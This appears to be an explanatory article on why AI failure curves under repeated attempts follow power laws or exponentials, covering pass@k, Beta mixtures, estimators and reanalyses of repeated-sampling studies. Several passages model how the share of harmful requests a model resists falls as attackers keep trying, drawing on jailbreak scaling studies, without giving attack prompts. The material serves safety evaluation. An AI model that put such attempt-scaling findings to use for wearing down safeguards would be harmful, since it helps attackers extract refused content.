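# Power-law and exponential curves in AI risk measurements, and how far simple statistical assumptions explain them

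## What exponential and power-law curves are

Exponentials and power laws are two simple curves that describe how one quantity changes with another. Both often appear in measurements of what AI systems can do and how they fail. When a language model gets more attempts at a mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks. When an attacker gets more attempts to persuade a model to comply with harmful requests, the share of requests it keeps refusing shrinks too. The shape of the curve determines what a test of a hundred attempts implies about a thousand or a million. Elementary statistics can produce both shapes without any special fact about AI, which raises the question of what explains the measured curves.

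### The two curves

A quantity decays exponentially when adding a fixed amount to the input always multiplies the output by the same factor. For an input k,

f(k) = A · r^k, with r between 0 and 1.

If r is 0.9, each further step removes a tenth of whatever remains. A quantity decays as a power law when *multiplying* the input by a fixed amount always multiplies the output by the same factor:

f(k) = a · k^(−b).

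The exponent b sets how steep the decay is. Halving f requires doubling k when b = 1 and quadrupling it when b = 0.5. The constants A and a only set the height of the curve.

Logarithms turn each formula into a straight line, though on different axes. For the exponential, log f = log A + k · log r, which is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic (a semi-log plot). For the power law, log f = log a − b · log k, which is a straight line of slope −b when both axes are logarithmic (a log-log plot). An exponential bends downward more and more steeply on log-log axes, while a power law flattens out on semi-log axes.

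A curve's local exponent is its steepness at one point on log-log axes. The local exponent is constant for a power law but grows in proportion to k for an exponential, so an exponential is ten times as steep at k = 1,000 as at k = 100. Over a short range of k, though, this bend can be too slight to see, and almost any smooth curve can look like a straight line.

### From one attempt to a failure curve

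For one model on one task, the single-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during training, treats each attempt as a toss of a weighted coin. So does *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which gives every task its own true success probability. If the tosses are independent and p is constant, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which is an exponential with r = 1 − p. A task with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts and about a 0.5% chance after fifty.

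Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable when an evaluator sends the same prompt repeatedly and the model samples a fresh answer each time, but much less reasonable when an attacker reads each refusal and changes tactics.

Evaluators rarely care about a single task, so they average. The measure pass@k is the average chance, over a set of tasks, that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

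pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Averaging p across tasks before applying the formula gives a different and usually much higher answer than applying the formula to each task and then averaging. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which the research organisation METR tracks the abilities of AI agents, provides an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have p = 0.5, the average single-attempt success rate is 50% and pass@10 is about 67%. Averaging p first would treat every task as having p = 0.5, which gives a pass@10 of 99.9%.

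Attack success rate is the same quantity when "success" means that a model gives a harmful answer its developer trained it to refuse. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives both definitions, which differ only in what counts as a success. The idea also has other names. *Leak@k* (2025) applies it to "unlearning", the attempt to make a model forget particular knowledge, and measures how likely that knowledge is to appear in at least one of k answers.

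A failure curve is one minus pass@k, or one minus the attack success rate, plotted against k. For useful tasks, it shows the share still unsolved. For attacks, it shows the share of harmful requests that the model still resists, so a fast drop is bad for the defender.

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator runs n attempts at a task, counts c successes, and has to work from those. Putting c/n in place of p looks natural, but on average it understates pass@k. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, instead uses an estimator from 2021 work by Chen and colleagues:

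1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts and one success, half of all groups of five miss the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The plain substitution gives 41%. *QuestA* faults the plain formula for its variance, but bias is the more basic trouble, and *Leak@k* includes a short proof that the counting formula is free of it.

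This estimator works only up to k = n. An evaluator with 100 attempts per task therefore has no direct estimate for k = 1,000, and anything a published chart shows beyond k = 100 comes from an assumed curve. Every estimated point on a failure curve also reuses the same n attempts, so neighbouring points rise and fall together and the curve looks smoother than the amount of evidence would suggest.

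Following earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues fit the power law a · k^(−b) to the negative natural logarithm of pass@k, rather than to the failure rate, which is one minus pass@k. The two are nearly equal when failure is rare. For example, when pass@k is 90%, the failure rate is 0.10 and the negative logarithm is 0.105. When pass@k is 10%, they are 0.90 and 2.30. A line that is straight in one plot may therefore not be straight in the other at low values of k.

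### Three uses of the same words

So far, "power law" and "exponential" have described how an output changes with the number of attempts, an input that the evaluator controls. Much of the statistical literature instead uses these words for probability distributions over cases. Newman notes in a footnote to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that Newton's law of gravity has a power-law form with exponent 2, but he leaves such laws out of the article because they are not distributions.

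A plot of a distribution shows the size of a case on the horizontal axis and how common that size is on the vertical axis. Human heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The populations of American towns do not cluster this way. Newman puts the ratio of the largest population to the smallest at 150,000 or more, and the histogram of city sizes is close to a straight line on log-log axes. A power-law distribution has a density proportional to x^(−α), where α is its exponent. The share of cases of size x or larger also follows a power law, with exponent α − 1.

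That shift by one is easy to forget. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study for insurers, fits a power law to the sizes of cyber incidents, measured by a weighted count of victims, and finds α = 1.74. Incidents at least ten times as large should therefore be 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. The paper gives the correct figure, but its printed formula uses 1.74 instead of 0.74, which would make the larger incidents about 55 times rarer.

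Distributions and failure curves are related because the single-attempt success rates in a set of tasks have a distribution, and averaging the tasks' exponential failure curves over it can produce a power law. The distribution and the averaged curve are still different objects, with different exponents.

Exponential curves can also describe growth over calendar time. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is exponential growth of roughly sevenfold a year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Each data point is a different model, plotted by release date, rather than a repeated attempt. Over the whole period from 2019, the same analysis gives a doubling time of 196 days. A perfect exponential has only one doubling time, so the gap between the figures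 suggests that a single curve describes the period only roughly.

The everyday use of "exponential" to mean "fast" adds to the confusion. For a failure curve, though, that meaning is right in the long run, because an exponential always ends up far below a power law.

### How much hangs on the difference

Suppose two failure curves are both at 10% after 100 attempts. One is the power law k^(−0.5). The other is an exponential that starts at 100% with no attempts. A set of identical tasks with p of about 2.3% would produce this exponential.

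| Attempts (k) | Power law, k^(−0.5) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 79% |
| 50 | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | one in ten billion |
| 10,000 | 1% | one in 10^100 |

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the input by ten, so the power law falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or a little over three. The same step adds 100 attempts nine times, and each addition divides the exponential by ten, so the exponential falls by a factor of 10^9.

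The table could describe a test of two models in which attackers try to elicit answers to 1,000 harmful requests. After 100 attempts per request, each model still withstands about 100 requests, so a safety report that stopped there would give both the same score. After 1,000 attempts, the power-law model withstands about 32 requests and the exponential model withstands none. Lowering the failure share from 10% to 1% takes 100 more attempts per request under the exponential and 9,900 more under the power law.

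The power law in the table is also unrealistic at k = 1, where it equals 100%. That would mean every first attempt fails, which is false for most real sets of tasks. Power laws usually fit data only over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, note that distributions often follow a power law only above some minimum size.

### Minimal explanations and how to test them

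A minimal explanation of such a curve consists of a few assumptions about probabilities and how they are distributed. It doesn't describe what happens inside the model. For example, assuming that every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p gives an exponential curve, with p as the only parameter. Adding an assumption about how p varies from task to task gives a wider family of curves. Similarly, a life table forecasts deaths in a population quite well without explaining their medical causes.

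Simple statistical explanations are appealing because the same few assumptions might cover many models and many kinds of measurement. But two models with the same spread of success rates produce identical curves even if their inner workings are quite different, so researchers can learn little about mechanism from a good match. These explanations are also easy to invent after the fact, and researchers can use three tests to guard against that.

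Showing that a power law fits the data takes more than a straight line on a log-log chart. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power-law distribution with an exponent of exactly 2.5. Fitting a straight line to the log-log histogram gave an exponent of 2.26 with a stated error of 0.02, so the estimate was off by 12 times its stated error. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed numbers most probable, gave 2.500 with an error of 0.002. But a good estimate of the exponent doesn't show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore also check how often data from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the real data do, and they reject the law if the answer is 10% or less. The cyber incidents pass with 52%. Passing means only that the law is plausible, and with few data points nearly any distribution is.

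**It predicts data it was not fitted to.** A curve with enough adjustable numbers can run through any set of points, so a better test is to fit it to the first 100 attempts, then run the next 900 and compare them with its predictions. For the table above, that experiment would answer the question immediately. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a method for estimating b on simulated data whose exponent they already knew, and it did well with far fewer samples than the usual line-fitting. This is good evidence that the method works where a power law holds, but it isn't evidence that a given set of real tasks follows one.

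An assumption is better supported when rival assumptions fit the data less well. Clauset and colleagues compare the power law with alternatives such as the exponential and the log-normal (a distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve). They check which makes the observed data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is not, the data are not enough to choose between them. METR ran a similar comparison on its time horizons and found that an exponential fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It set aside the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. But METR notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so those data cannot distinguish the two. Failures on long tasks pose a similar problem, since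 a hazard rate that falls during a task and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can bend the curve in the same way.

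## How averaging over unequal tasks changes the curve

Averaging the exponential failure curves of unequal tasks can produce a power law because the easy tasks are solved early, leaving mostly hard ones. Suppose half of the tasks have a single-attempt success rate of 50% and the other half have 1%. The first attempt solves 25.5% of all the tasks. After five attempts, 49% of the tasks remain, nearly all of them hard, so the sixth attempt solves only 2.6% of those. The average curve flattens because the mix of unsolved tasks changes, even though each task's success rate stays the same.

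### The mixture identity

One task fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. For a whole set of tasks, let g(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates, so that g(p) dp is the share of tasks with a rate between p and p + dp. The failure curve is then a mixture of exponentials, each weighted by how common its p is:

failure(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k g(p) dp.

For a finite list of tasks the integral is just an average. Comparing one attempt with the next gives

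failure(k + 1) / failure(k) = 1 − (average p of the tasks still unsolved after k attempts).

The average on the right falls as k grows because tasks with a high p tend to drop out first. As a result, the curve for a mixture of unequal tasks always flattens out on semi-log axes, where a single exponential is a straight line.

The simplest case is a uniform distribution, with p equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then g(p) = 1 and

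failure(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. Apart from the 1 added to k, which becomes negligible as k grows, this is a power law with exponent 1. A set of identical tasks with p = 50% has the same average success rate, but only 0.2% of them would remain unsolved after nine attempts.

In the uniform case, tasks still unsolved after k failures have an average p of 1/(k + 2), which is 50% at the start and 1% after 98 failures. This average would stay constant if the curve were exponential, and would shrink roughly like b/k if it were a power law with exponent b.

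In the long run, the curve depends only on the hard tail, meaning the tasks with p close to zero. After k attempts, a task with p = 10/k has less than a 0.01% chance of remaining unsolved, while a task with p = 0.1/k has about a 90% chance. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks whose p is below 1/k. At k = 1,000, it makes no difference whether the easier tasks have a p of 30% or 60%.

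### The Beta distribution in closed form

The Beta distribution is a flexible family for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α controls what happens near zero: tasks crowd towards p = 0 when α is below 1 and thin out there when α is above 1. The parameter β does the same at the other end. (This α is unrelated to the exponent of a power-law distribution such as city sizes.)

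Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the power of (1 − p), so the integrand still has the Beta form and the integral has a known value:

failure(k) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. Raising the argument of a gamma function from about k to about k + α multiplies its value by roughly k^α. For large k, then,

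failure(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α).

The exponent b equals the Beta parameter α, and β affects only the curve's height. Setting α = β = 1 gives the uniform case and 1/(k + 1). Levi first derived this result for language models in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), and Schaeffer and colleagues later included it among several worked cases. Levi uses p for the chance of failure, so the two parameters are swapped and the exponent in that paper is β.

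With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average single-attempt success rate is 10%. The exact failure rate is 90% after one attempt, 55% after ten, 20% after 100 and 6.5% after 1,000. If every task had p = 10%, the failure rate after 100 attempts would be 0.003%.

The power law also sets in slowly in this example. The local exponent is 0.35 at k = 10 and 0.48 at k = 100, compared with a final value of 0.5, so a straight line fitted to the first few dozen points would understate b. Plotting the negative logarithm of pass@k, as Schaeffer and colleagues do, happens to help here. Its average slopes over the three tenfold steps in k are 0.46, 0.54 and 0.53, compared with 0.22, 0.43 and 0.49 for the failure rate.

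### Which distributions give a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general result that covers the Beta case. If the density of p behaves like C · p^(b−1) near zero, for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

failure(k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b).

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest derivation, which needs only the substitution z = pk. The factor (1 − p)^k becomes (1 − z/k)^k, which tends to e^(−z) as k grows. The density becomes C · (z/k)^(b−1), and dp becomes dz/k. The powers of k combine to give k^(−b), and the remaining integral, of e^(−z) z^(b−1), is Γ(b) by definition.

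The rough rule about 1/k estimates the failure rate as the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which is (C/b) · k^(−b). The actual failure rate is Γ(b + 1) times that share. For b between 0 and 1, Γ(b + 1) lies between 0.89 and 1, so the rule overestimates the failure rate by at most 13% once k is large.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a converse. If the failure rate behaves like A · k^(−b) for large k, the density near zero must behave like [A/Γ(b)] · p^(b−1), under the mild conditions that no tasks have p exactly equal to zero and that the density is continuous near zero, without wild oscillations. Their proof matches powers of k and is fairly informal. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical result, needs no conditions on the density and gives a slightly weaker conclusion that is enough for practical purposes. It shows that the *share* of tasks with p below x must behave like A · x^b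 / Γ(b + 1).

Schaeffer and colleagues work out which simple distributions qualify:

| Distribution of p | Failure rate for large k | Power law? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to some maximum m | 1/(mk) | Yes, b = 1 |
| Beta | constant · k^(−α) | Yes, b = α |
| Kumaraswamy (similar in shape to the Beta) | constant · k^(−α) | Yes, b = α |
| Continuous Bernoulli (density falls exponentially with p) | constant / k | Yes, b = 1 |
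| Any continuous density that is positive at zero | constant / k | Yes, b = 1 |
| All tasks have the same p | (1 − p)^k | No |
| Uniform from a floor a > 0 upwards | constant · (1 − a)^k / k | No |
| Reciprocal (density proportional to 1/p) above a floor a > 0 | constant · (1 − a)^k / k | No |

A log-normal spread of p doesn't qualify either, because its density near zero vanishes faster than any power of p.

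An exponent of exactly 1 needs little explanation, because almost any distribution of p that extends to zero without thinning out or piling up there will produce it. Other exponents require a more specific distribution, in which the share of tasks below a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold drops tenfold. With b = 0.3, about half of the tasks with p below 1% also have p below 0.1%, and about half of those have p below 0.01%. The theorems don't explain why real tasks should be distributed this way. They replace a question about the curve with one about the distribution of difficulty, which is progress mainly because researchers can estimate that distribution separately.

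Levi observes that the average over tasks is a Laplace transform, which can be inverted, so a perfectly known failure curve would also determine the whole distribution of difficulty. But the inversion greatly magnifies noise, so with real data, quite different distributions of p can fit the same curve about equally well.

A task with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, which is finite for every task. But when the exponent b is below 1, the average over all tasks is infinite, because the rare, very hard tasks need so many attempts. Meir and colleagues show that if someone works on each task until it is solved before starting the next, the number of solved tasks grows only like t^b, where t is the total number of attempts. With b = 0.5, solving twice as many tasks takes four times as many attempts. If they instead try every unsolved task once before returning to any of them, the number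 solved grows in proportion to t as long as the pool of tasks is large. A finite set of solvable tasks has a finite average, but a few of the hardest tasks can account for most of it.

### Floors and impossible tasks

The power-law result assumes that the population contains solvable tasks of every difficulty, with p as close to zero as one likes. The hardest tasks might instead have a floor, a lowest success rate that is above zero, or some tasks might be impossible. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers all of these possibilities. It comes from a study of attacks on safety-trained models, but the mathematics applies to any kind of success:

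failure(k) ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) e^(−μk) k^(−ν).

The parameter μ sets the floor on the chance of success in a single attempt, which is 1 − e^(−μ), or about μ when μ is small. The highest chance of failing a single attempt is then e^(−μ). The parameters c and ν describe how many tasks are close to the floor. For small ε, the share of tasks whose failure chance is at least (1 − ε) · e^(−μ) is about c · ε^ν. A small ν means that many tasks are nearly as hard as the hardest.

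The formula follows in four steps.

1. Let Y be a task's failure chance divided by the highest possible one, so that Y = (1 − p)/e^(−μ) and lies between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then e^(−μk) times the average of Y^k.
2. For any random quantity Y between 0 and 1, the average of Y^k equals ∫₀¹ k y^(k−1) Pr(Y ≥ y) dy.
3. When k is large, y^(k−1) is tiny unless y is close to 1, so only the tasks near the floor matter. Write y = 1 − ε and replace Pr(Y ≥ y) with c · ε^ν.
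4. Substitute z = kε. The factor (1 − z/k)^(k−1) tends to e^(−z), and what is left is c · k^(−ν) times the integral of e^(−z) z^ν, which is Γ(ν + 1).

When μ = 0, the formula agrees with the result of Schaeffer and colleagues. The share of tasks with p below ε is then c · ε^ν, so the density is cν · p^(ν−1), which gives b = ν and C = cν. Since νΓ(ν) = Γ(ν + 1), the two expressions for the failure rate are identical.

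Different values of μ and ν give four kinds of curve. If there is no floor (μ = 0) and ν is above zero, the curve is a power law. If every task is at the floor, then ν = 0 and c = 1, and the formula reduces to e^(−μk), the ordinary exponential. If there is a floor and the tasks are spread out above it, the curve is the product of an exponential and a power law. If μ and ν are both zero, the failure rate levels off at c, the share of impossible tasks.

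The following four sets of tasks illustrate these cases. In each set, the average success rate on a single attempt is 10%.

| Set of tasks | μ | ν | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 10% | 0.105 | 0 | 35% | 0.003% | 2 in 10^46 |
| p uniform from 0 to 20% | 0 | 1 | 42% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| p uniform from 1% to 19% | 0.01 | 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 0.00002% |
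| Half have p = 20%, half are impossible | 0 | 0 | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The two uniform sets are almost impossible to tell apart after ten attempts, but they differ by a factor of about 20,000 after 1,000. The local exponent of the product curve is ν + μk once k is large enough for the formula to hold. The curve therefore looks like a power law while k is well below ν/μ, and the exponential dominates beyond that. For the set with a 1% floor, the change comes at around 100 attempts, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 or 30 would be unlikely to notice the floor. Halder and colleagues interpret the effect of some attacks on a model as a change from μ = 0 to μ above zero.

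Impossible tasks cause the opposite error. Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible and the failure rate on the rest after k attempts is k^(−0.5). The overall failure rate is then 14.5% after 100 attempts and 8.0% after 1,000, which looks like an exponent of 0.26 instead of 0.5. Levi's version of the Beta model accounts for this by multiplying pass@k by a ceiling below 1. But nobody can observe that a task is impossible. A task that has failed 1,000 times might have p = 0 or p = 0.01%, and these imply very different curves beyond 1,000 attempts.

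A real test set has a finite number of tasks, so one of the solvable tasks has the lowest p. Once k is well past 1/p for that task, it dominates the average and the curve turns exponential. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes this effect in attack data. It happens even if the population the tasks came from has no floor. As a rule of thumb, the power law ends when the expected number of unsolved tasks drops to about one. An exponential drop before then is a sign of a real floor, while a drop at that point may only reflect the size of the test set.

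### The same effect in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem when studying memory and learning. A forgetting curve shows how much people remember as time passes, and a practice curve shows how their performance on a task improves with repetition. Both often look like power laws when researchers average over many people. Since the 1950s, some psychologists have warned that the averaging itself could produce this shape.

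Averaging the exponential curves of just two people can produce a curve that a power function fits better. Suppose one person's recall is 95% at the first test and falls by 5% of its current value at each later test, while the other's starts at 75% and falls by 95% of its current value each time. Their average recall at the first three tests is 85%, 47% and 43%. A power function fits these averages with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.93, against 0.84 for an exponential. A geometric average avoids this distortion because it averages the logarithms of the curves. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and the average of straight lines is also a straight line, so the averaged curve is still exponential.

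The choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging can change which curve fits real data better. In the first of Keppel and Underwood's 1962 experiments on short-term forgetting, a power function fits the arithmetic average over trials better than an exponential does, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.92. An exponential fits the geometric average of the same trials better, with 0.99 against 0.97. In their second experiment, the power function fits both averages better.

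Averaging unequal exponentials produces something close to a power law only if enough of them decay slowly relative to the range of the experiment. In simulated experiments with 20 people, whose decay rates followed a bell curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the power function fitted the averaged data better only 5% of the time. This is because, by the mathematics above, a person counts as part of the slow tail over 20 time steps only if their rate is below about 1/20, and just 7% of that bell curve lies there.

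Psychologists can test whether averaging produces the power law by looking at individuals' curves, but the evidence from these is divided. For learning, *Power laws of learning and forgetting* notes that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individuals' curves were exponential. The later *Refining the Law of Practice* accounts for some candidate curves being more flexible than others, and supports a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the experimental set-ups it covers. For forgetting, another analysis found that individual curves also fit a power function much better than an exponential. Averaging therefore explains some of psychology's power laws, but probably not all.

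The comparison with AI has limits. Psychologists usually want to know the law for one person's memory, so they treat a shape created by averaging as an artefact. An evaluator who asks what share of harmful requests will eventually succeed wants the average itself, and its shape is a real property of the test. The exponential for a single task is also better justified than the exponential for a single person, because it follows directly from independent attempts with a constant success probability p. When the horizontal axis is time spent on a long task, an exponential is not guaranteed, and the shape of individual curves is again open to dispute.

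### What the derivation assumes

Everything above relies on independent attempts, a fixed p for each task and a fixed mix of tasks. Levi offers a model without the first assumption that fits measured pass@k curves about as well when k is large. In this model all tasks are equally hard, but the attempts resemble one another, so that k attempts are worth only

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/k^s

independent ones, where s measures how quickly new attempts lose their value. When s = 1 this sum grows like the logarithm of k, and (1 − p) raised to that power is proportional to k^(ln(1 − p)). That is a power law with exponent −ln(1 − p), or 0.36 when p = 30%, from tasks that don't differ at all. When s is above 1 the sum stops growing, and the curve has a plateau even though no task is impossible. A power-law failure curve is therefore not enough to show that tasks are unequal. The converse theorem gives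 that conclusion only if attempts are independent.

Curves for single tasks could distinguish the two explanations, since they are exponential in a mixture but not in Levi's model of correlated attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues plot such curves and find that they are exponential, but this is weak evidence because the standard counting formula they use gives a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. A better argument for independence is that each attempt is sampled afresh from the same prompt.

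The assumption of a fixed p is more easily violated, and the effect on the curve depends on whether the variation persists from one attempt to the next. Suppose an attacker has two wordings of the same request, one with p = 20% and one that never works. If the attacker picks a wording at random for each attempt, every attempt has a 10% chance of success and the failure curve is an exponential. If the attacker picks one at random and keeps using it, the average failure curve levels off at 50%. These two cases, which use the same model and wordings, are the first and last rows of the table of four sets.

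The value of b depends on both the model and the set of tasks. If the designers of a benchmark remove every task that a model failed on all 1,000 attempts, they cut off most of the tail below about p = 0.1%, and a power law can become nearly exponential. Adding a few questions with wrong answer keys creates a plateau. Neither change affects the model itself, so comparing b between two models is meaningful only if both attempted the same tasks.

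## Repeated attempts at the same problems

Mathematics and coding problems are good for testing the mixture explanation because a program can check each answer and researchers can run thousands of attempts per problem. Much of the evidence comes from one set of measurements from 2024, which several groups have since reanalysed.

### The 2024 measurements

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem on four benchmarks: school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a proof checker can verify (MiniF2F-MATH) and programming contests (CodeContests). They stopped at 250 attempts on a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full run of a software agent trying to fix a real bug. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt with no access to earlier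 answers, so the attempts were independent by design.

More attempts raised the success rate in almost every case, but by far less than they would have if all problems were equally hard. The last column below shows the rate expected under that assumption, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average single-attempt success rate and k is the number of attempts.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts | If every problem had the average p |
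|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | over 99.99% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | over 99.99% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |

Brown and colleagues fitted a power law, a · k^(−b), to the negative logarithm of pass@k. The fit was close for most curves but visibly off on MiniF2F-MATH. For Gemma-2B, the fit only describes the curve. The theorems that connect b to the hard tail apply when k is large enough for most problems to be solved, and Gemma-2B still failed on 93% of the problems.

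The end of such a curve can also depend on very few problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of 128 MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.44% within 10,000, which left two unsolved. The failure rate fell from 17.1% to 1.6%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.52. The exponent would have been 0.67 with one unsolved problem and 0.43 with three.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have curves of the same shape when k is on a logarithmic axis, with better models' curves shifted to the left. The mixture explanation can account for this if a better model multiplies every small p by the same factor c. Then (1 − cp)^k is close to (1 − p)^(ck), so a model with three times the success rate on every problem does about as well in 100 attempts as the other does in 300.

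### Single problems and their average

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems. The average followed a power law, while single problems followed near-exponentials, which the counting formula would produce whether or not the explanation was right. The measured distribution of p is more informative. In most cases the highest p in the set was only roughly 1% or 10%, and near zero the density roughly followed the power law that the theorems require. They got a good fit with a Kumaraswamy distribution once they let its upper limit vary.

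10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure a p much below 0.01%. The data therefore support a power-law tail over two or three factors of ten in p, and it is an assumption that the tail continues below that range.

Levi instead fitted the Beta model directly to the averaged curves from the 2024 data. The typical exponent was about 0.35, and the other Beta parameter ranged from 2 to 20. Together, these values imply average single-attempt success rates between roughly 2% and 15%. At that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts.

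These analyses use the same samples, so they do not independently confirm one another. Brown and colleagues released the result of every attempt, and AIMS's *Large Language Monkeys* page hosts the records for 525 problems.

### Predicting the curve from fewer attempts

The usual way to extrapolate is to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts n, fit a straight line on log-log axes and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a distributional estimator, which fits the spread of p first and computes the curve afterwards:

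1. Make n attempts at each problem and record the share that succeed.
2. Sort the problems into bins by that share. The lowest bin holds the problems with no successes, whose p could be anywhere from zero to about 1/n.
3. Choose the parameters of a Beta or Kumaraswamy distribution, with an adjustable upper limit, that make the bin counts most probable.
4. Compute pass@k from the fitted distribution for any k, and read off the exponent.

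The unsolved problems help here, because their number indicates how heavy the hard tail is even though their individual success rates are unknown.

The distributional estimator and the straight-line fit gave similar exponents when they used all the real attempts. On simulated data with a known exponent, the distributional estimator's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. These comparisons don't measure how well either method predicts a real pass@k curve.

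Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, including Schaeffer and Levi, ran that test in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). They took data sets with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, hid most of the attempts, and predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem.

Both older methods did poorly. The straight line often predicted success rates above 100%. The points it is fitted to reuse the same attempts and differ in precision, and the power law may not yet hold even at the largest k in the fit. The binned estimator consistently predicted too low a pass@k at large k. Kazdan and colleagues traced this to the bins. When they gave the estimator problems with p spread uniformly from 0 to 1, it put too much weight near zero.

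Their replacement skips the bins and fits the raw counts. If p follows a Beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. A problem with no successes has an ordinary probability under this formula, and n can differ between problems. They exploit the second property by always giving the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts.

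A variance calculation for a simpler estimator supports this choice. The best number of attempts for a problem is proportional to the square root of p · (1 − p)^(2k−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2k). For predicting pass@1,000, the best allocation therefore gives the most attempts to problems with p near 0.05%.

The new method came closest to the true curves across models and data sets, though Kazdan and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain on real data came from the sampling rule. In the earlier paper, Schaeffer and colleagues found the adjustable upper limit critical for a good fit, but Kazdan and colleagues found that it didn't improve predictions. Both findings can be true, since an extra parameter that helps describe 10,000 attempts may be impossible to estimate accurately from 50.

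### How training changes the hard tail

The exponent isn't fixed for a given kind of task, because training changes p. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, works this out for a linear model that predicts a number. Each example has its own amount of noise, and an attempt succeeds if the prediction lands close enough to a fresh noisy answer. An example can be hard because its answers are very noisy, or because an undertrained model's prediction is off. The failure curve is then a sum of two power laws:

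failure(k) ≈ c₁ · k^(−b₀) + c₂ · k^(−γ).

The exponent b₀ depends only on how noise varies between examples. The exponent γ is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. The smaller exponent dominates at large k, so the measured b rises with more training data until it reaches b₀. Levi concludes that a developer with a fixed budget should favour training while b is still rising and extra attempts after that.

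Two small experiments showed the same rise and plateau. One used images that human labellers had disagreed about, and the other trained a small language model on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions from a larger model. It is unclear how far the result carries over to large language models. Levi notes that a stronger model may make the task itself easier, which would move the plateau.

Reinforcement learning seems able to do the opposite. In the version that most reasoning models use, the model writes several answers to each training problem, a program marks them, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models, called base models, overtook them at some k in the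 tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions does add some.

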